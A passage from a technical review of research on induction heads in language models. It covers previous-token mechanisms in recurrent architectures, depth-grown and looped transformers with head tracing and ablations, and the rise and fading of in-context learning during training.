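Training was less reliable with an intermediate memory. The carrying circuit formed in only three of five seeds, and average accuracy was 79.7 per cent. Cheng and colleagues traced part of the problem to the short convolution, whose weights both routes share even though carrying needs the previous token and the memory often does better with the current one. With separate weights for the two routes, the circuit formed in all five seeds and accuracy rose to 96.3 per cent. Preventing the memory's updates from opposing those for carrying had a similar effect.

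They also tried initializing some of the convolution weights to favor the previous token. In small models with a longer recurrent block, all five seeds then learned to recall within 1,600 steps, while none did from the default initialization. In all six pairs of runs with language models of 79 and 318 million parameters, the same change strengthened matching in the earlier of the two attention layers they measured but made recall over short distances worse. It had no clear effect on overall perplexity. Sabry and Belz's copying snippets also promoted the circuit without producing a better language model.

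Suppressing the carrying of the previous token early in training had a different effect. In one 79-million-parameter model, Cheng and colleagues weakened the previous-token weights in the first group of recurrent layers for the first 3,000 of 30,000 steps. By the end of training, the main circuit was in the second group and the attention layer after it. The weakening stopped after step 3,000, but by then the later layers apparently already did the task. This is a single run, but it suggests that the model needed to carry the previous token somewhere, though not in a particular place.

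### The replaceable part of induction

The previous-token head is the most replaceable part of the induction circuit. Mixed keys, short convolutions, narrow windows and recurrent layers can all replace it, and some of them make the circuit form sooner. The link it creates between adjacent tokens is much harder to do without. Mamba failed at recall when it had no convolution to make this link and didn't learn to make it through its recurrent part.

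The strong-memory model is probably not an exception. Its recurrent layer computes keys after the short convolution has mixed the vectors of nearby tokens, so the key stored with "Oslo" can contain information about "Anna". The layer would then associate the two internally, and the test for carrying information between layers wouldn't detect it. Removing the convolution would show whether the model's recall depends on this mixing.

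Recurrent layers can also replace full attention, but they have to fit all the key-value pairs into a state of fixed size, whereas attention keeps a separate key and value for every position. Arora and colleagues cite a proof by Jelassi and colleagues that direct retrieval from such a state has a lower capacity as sequences grow. A recurrent layer can therefore replace attention well for a few dozen pairs but poorly for thousands.

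Each of these architectures had another route built in from the start, so the experiments don't show that an ordinary transformer could learn induction without previous-token heads. Olsson and colleagues saw position-based induction in GPT-2, which suggests that an ordinary transformer might. Training one with attention to the previous token blocked throughout would test this more directly, provided that its heads couldn't get the same information in two steps.

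## Building depth by copying or repeating layers

In ordinary training, every layer of a transformer starts from its own random weights. Researchers can instead grow a model by training a few layers, duplicating some of them, and repeating this until the model reaches its full depth. The copies start out identical and then train separately. A looped model runs one block of layers several times for each token, using the same weights each time.

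Copying or repeating layers lets a computation that works at one depth reappear at another, which could affect how many induction heads a model has and how much its predictions depend on them.

### Three models with 36 layers

Kapl and colleagues trained three language models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The dense model had 36 separate layers from the start. The looped model runs ten layers once, a block of eight layers twice, and another ten layers once. The grown model started with four layers and gained four at a time, using a method called LIDAS that copies the middle four. For example, a model with layers 0 to 7 becomes

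$$[0,\,1,\,2,\,3,\,4,\,5,\;\;2,\,3,\,4,\,5,\;\;6,\,7],$$

where each number shows which old layer supplies the weights. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) introduced LIDAS and reported that it matched or beat ordinary training on reasoning benchmarks.

| | Dense | Grown | Looped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers run per token | 36 | 36 at the end | 36 |
| Layers with their own weights | 36 | 36 at the end | 28 |
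| Parameters (billions) | About 3 | About 3 | About 2.45 |
| Training compute (dense = 100) | 100 | About 74 | About 100 |
| Nine multiple-choice tests (per cent) | 61.33 | 62.89 | 60.53 |
| MMLU (per cent) | 39.15 | 39.28 | 38.32 |

Each model was trained only once, so the small differences on MMLU could easily be noise. The grown model's advantage on the nine tests is more credible, because LIDAS also beat the dense model on them in separate comparisons at 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters.

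### A poor start and a better finish

On long web documents, both the grown and the looped model predicted early tokens worse than the dense model, especially the first eight. The grown model matched the dense model by around the 1,000th token and did better after that. Since about three quarters of the positions in these 4,096-token texts come after that point, its average loss was also lower. The looped model narrowed the gap but still had a higher loss than the dense model at the end of the text.

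Both nevertheless had a larger token-loss difference than the dense model. For a model $m$, the advantage on this measure is

$$\Delta_m - \Delta_{\text{dense}} = \big(L^{m}_{50} - L^{\text{dense}}_{50}\big) - \big(L^{m}_{500} - L^{\text{dense}}_{500}\big).$$

A model can have a larger token-loss difference than the dense model even if it is worse at both positions. For example, if its loss is 0.05 nats higher at the 50th token and 0.02 higher at the 500th, its token-loss difference is 0.03 larger. The looped model showed this pattern. Even the grown model was slightly behind at the 500th token, so its lower loss later in the text is better evidence that it uses context well.

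The looped model's loss may be higher because it has fewer parameters. *SMELT* (2026) tested looping in mixture-of-experts models, making the looped models narrower and giving them more experts so that they closely matched ordinary models in compute per token, total parameters and memory for keys and values. The looped models then had a lower loss at every size tested. Their average gain was 1.52 times as large on documents of more than 256 tokens as on shorter ones, while adding parameters to an ordinary model helped about equally on long and short documents. The looped models also ran more layers at a smaller width, so repeating weights was not the only change.

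### Few-shot tasks

On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the grown and looped models were more accurate than the dense model with any number of examples from zero to eight. The grown model's lead increased with more examples, reaching about 7 percentage points at eight, when the looped model's lead had almost disappeared. On eight other few-shot tasks, the grown model did better on average at multiple choice and generating answers, while the looped model's advantage was mainly in generating answers.

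In *SMELT*, the looped models led by 0.9 points without examples and by 1.9 points with one, and the lead then stayed about the same up to eight examples. The initial 0.9 points don't show that looped models learn more from examples, but looping does seem to help models use them, because the lead grew when examples were added. Most of that help came from the first example.

Kapl and colleagues also trained small models to infer an artificial language from sample strings, using four seeds per model type. The test languages were new, so the models could not have memorised them. The grown and looped models predicted the permitted next symbols more accurately than the dense model, starting after about 15 symbols of the first string. The looped model was twice as wide as the others, so each of its layers takes roughly four times as much compute to run. The grown model had the same width as the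 dense one, so its result is better evidence for reusing layers.

### Tracing induction heads to the starting layers

Growing a model by copying whole layers lets a researcher trace any head in the final model back to a head in the starting model. This avoids having to match heads between separately trained models.

Kapl and colleagues traced the 12 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the grown model (2 per cent of its 576 heads) back to four heads in the starting model. Ten came from heads 9 and 10 in layer 2 (counting from zero), which already had high scores before the first duplication. The other two each came from a different head that had a low score at that stage, so not every strong induction head inherited its function.

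With LIDAS, the final model's layers descend from starting layers 0, 1, 2 and 3 in a repeating order, so every fourth layer from 2 to 34 comes from the original layer 2. The two early induction heads therefore have 18 descendants in the final model, including themselves. Ten of those 18 were among the top 12 heads, and the other two came from the remaining 558.

The two early heads may not have developed independently. Heads in this model share keys and values in groups of four, and under the usual numbering heads 9 and 10 belong to the same group. They would then differ only in their queries and in how they write to the residual stream.

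The four-layer model had enough time to form induction heads before its first duplication. Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that, with these batch and context sizes, induction heads begin to form after about 315 updates, and the first duplication came after about 2,750. That duplication copied all four layers, including any previous-token heads that supplied the induction heads. A copied induction head could therefore use what either the original previous-token heads or their copies wrote to the residual stream. Kapl and colleagues didn't trace the previous-token heads, so it is unclear which source the copied induction heads used.

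Each early duplication temporarily lowered the prefix-matching scores, probably because the inserted layers changed the input to everything after them. The scores soon recovered, and the average of the top 2 per cent ended higher than in the dense model.

In the looped model, the same heads scored high in both passes through the shared block. This is less surprising, because each head runs twice with the same weights, though on different inputs. The dense model had no comparable repetition. All three models leave out position information in every fourth layer, so the dense model's result suggests that this omission alone doesn't cause the repeating pattern.

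Function-vector (FV) heads showed similar repetition but appeared later. In the grown model, the top 12 FV heads came from eight ancestors, and two of those ancestors accounted for six of the heads.

There is also evidence that copied layers stay partly interchangeable. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) reran a block of four middle layers in finished models. This improved grown models' accuracy on a word-copying task, as much as doubling it, even though these models had never trained with repeated layers. Dense models rarely benefited.

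The family tree shows where the final heads came from, but not whether the model needed those ancestors to develop induction. Resetting the two early heads to random weights just before the first duplication would test this. Other heads might well take over, as they did in Singh and colleagues' two-layer models.

### Removing the copied heads

To test whether the models used these heads, Kapl and colleagues repeated Yin and Steinhardt's ablation with exclusion, removing between 1 and 20 per cent of heads. At the larger shares, removing induction heads lowered both few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference more in the grown and looped models than in the dense model. Removing FV heads still lowered few-shot accuracy the most in all three models.

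With 9 per cent of heads removed, the increase in loss from losing FV heads levelled off at later positions in the text, while the increase from losing induction heads kept growing. Induction heads eventually mattered more than FV heads for predicting late tokens in the grown and looped models, but FV heads still mattered more in the dense model.

The grown model may depend more on induction heads because it has more strong ones. Removing 51 heads (9 per cent) from each model removes more induction when many of those heads are good copies. The result would then mean that more of the grown model's computation goes through induction, not that each induction head matters more. Copies can also replace one another when only a few are missing, which would explain why the difference between the models appeared only when Kapl and colleagues removed many heads.

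That explanation fits the looped model less well, because its top heads scored about the same as the dense model's. It may use the same amount of matching more heavily in later layers, but the ablations don't test this. The ablations also cover only one training run per model, so the seed could explain some of the difference.

### Losing the ability to learn from context

A model can sometimes answer either from the prompt or from associations stored in its weights. The training task in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) allowed both. Each sequence contained eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by another character to label. Three of the eight always belonged to the same class as the final character, but each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels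 instead.

They tested the two solutions separately. To test learning from context, they relabelled the classes 0 and 1 at random in each sequence. To test recall of stored labels, they left the right class out of the prompt. Accuracy on the first test rose early in training and later fell towards chance, while accuracy on the second slowly increased. The training loss kept falling throughout, so one could not tell from it that the models were getting worse at learning from context. They used two seeds, which gave similar results, and found no consistent effect of depth.

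They suggest that the context solution fades because some attention always goes to the wrong examples. A stored answer can therefore achieve a slightly lower loss, even when both solutions are always right. Penalising large weights preserved the context solution for as long as they trained the model.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that the replacement can be a mixture of the two. They used two-layer transformers without MLPs and only two labelled characters per prompt. Suppose character X had label 24 during training and Y had label 25, but the prompt pairs X with 25 and Y with 24. Asked about X, a model that learns from context would answer 25, but late in training their models answered 24. The models had stored the association, but they still needed the label to appear in the prompt because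 they copied it from there.

The induction heads in the second layer hardly changed during this switch. Replacing the second layer's weights with its final weights made little difference at checkpoints after the induction circuit had formed. The first-layer heads, however, changed from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. The key at a label's position then no longer represented the character before it, so the second-layer heads matched the query to the label itself and retrieved a memorised association.

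A simplified version of their mathematical model, with single numbers instead of vectors, shows how the two solutions can both help and displace each other:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big[(1-abc)^2 + \mu\big]\,(1-dbc)^2 + \alpha\,a^2 d^2.$$

Here $b$ and $c$ stand for the shared second-layer parts, $a$ for previous-token attention and $d$ for attention to the current position. The last term penalises using both kinds of attention at once. The context solution ($a=b=c=1$, $d=0$) has a loss of $\mu$, which was 0.1 in the simulation, while the mixed solution ($a=0$, $b=c=d=1$) has a loss of zero. In the full model, $d$ is a longer vector than $a$ and takes longer to learn, so the context solution appears first and the mixed solution later replaces it.

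The shared parts also help the context solution form. A new model learned slowly on data that could be solved only from context, but it learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave it the final second-layer weights from a model that had already switched to the mixed solution. They also made the context solution last by putting the exact image from the question in the prompt, instead of another drawing of the same character. This made matching easier and removed the advantage of stored labels.

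### How growth and looping change the competition

Kapl and colleagues reused the task with eight labelled characters to train four kinds of model, with four seeds each: a four-layer dense model, a 12-layer dense model, a model that looped four layers three times, and a model that grew from four layers to 12. In the 12-layer dense model, the ability to learn from context again rose and then declined. The grown and looped models kept more of this ability over 40 million training steps but were worse at recalling stored labels.

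The grown model performed much like the four-layer dense model on both tests, even though it reached its full depth by step 100,000 and so had 12 independent layers for more than 99 per cent of training. Its early training as a shallow model apparently had a lasting effect, and that may have preserved the context solution, rather than the copying of layers. Growing the model from four layers by adding layers with random weights, instead of copies, would show whether the copying matters.

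The looped model recalled far fewer stored labels than the grown model, and therefore fewer than the four-layer dense model. The dense model has the same number of distinct layers as the looped model, so a smaller number of weights doesn't explain the looped model's poor recall. The looped model may have relied more on context, or it may have learned the mixed solution. The test for stored labels leaves the right label out of the prompt, so a model that needs to find it there would fail. Swapping the labels, as in the 2025 experiments, would distinguish these possibilities.

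Kapl and colleagues reassigned the labels in every sequence, so that models could find the answer only from context. In a comparison using eight seeds, the grown, looped and four-layer dense models all learned this task earlier than the 12-layer dense model. All four kinds of model came close to 100 per cent accuracy within a million steps, so reusing layers mainly affected how soon they learned the task.

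These experiments encourage memorisation much more than ordinary language training does. A model has to label each of the 1,613 classes about 800,000 times in 40 million steps of 32 sequences each. The image models also trained without weight decay, while the 3-billion-parameter language models used it. In all three language models, few-shot accuracy rose during training. Their token-loss differences fell, mainly because they improved more at predicting early tokens than late ones, so the fall doesn't show that they were losing the ability to learn from context.
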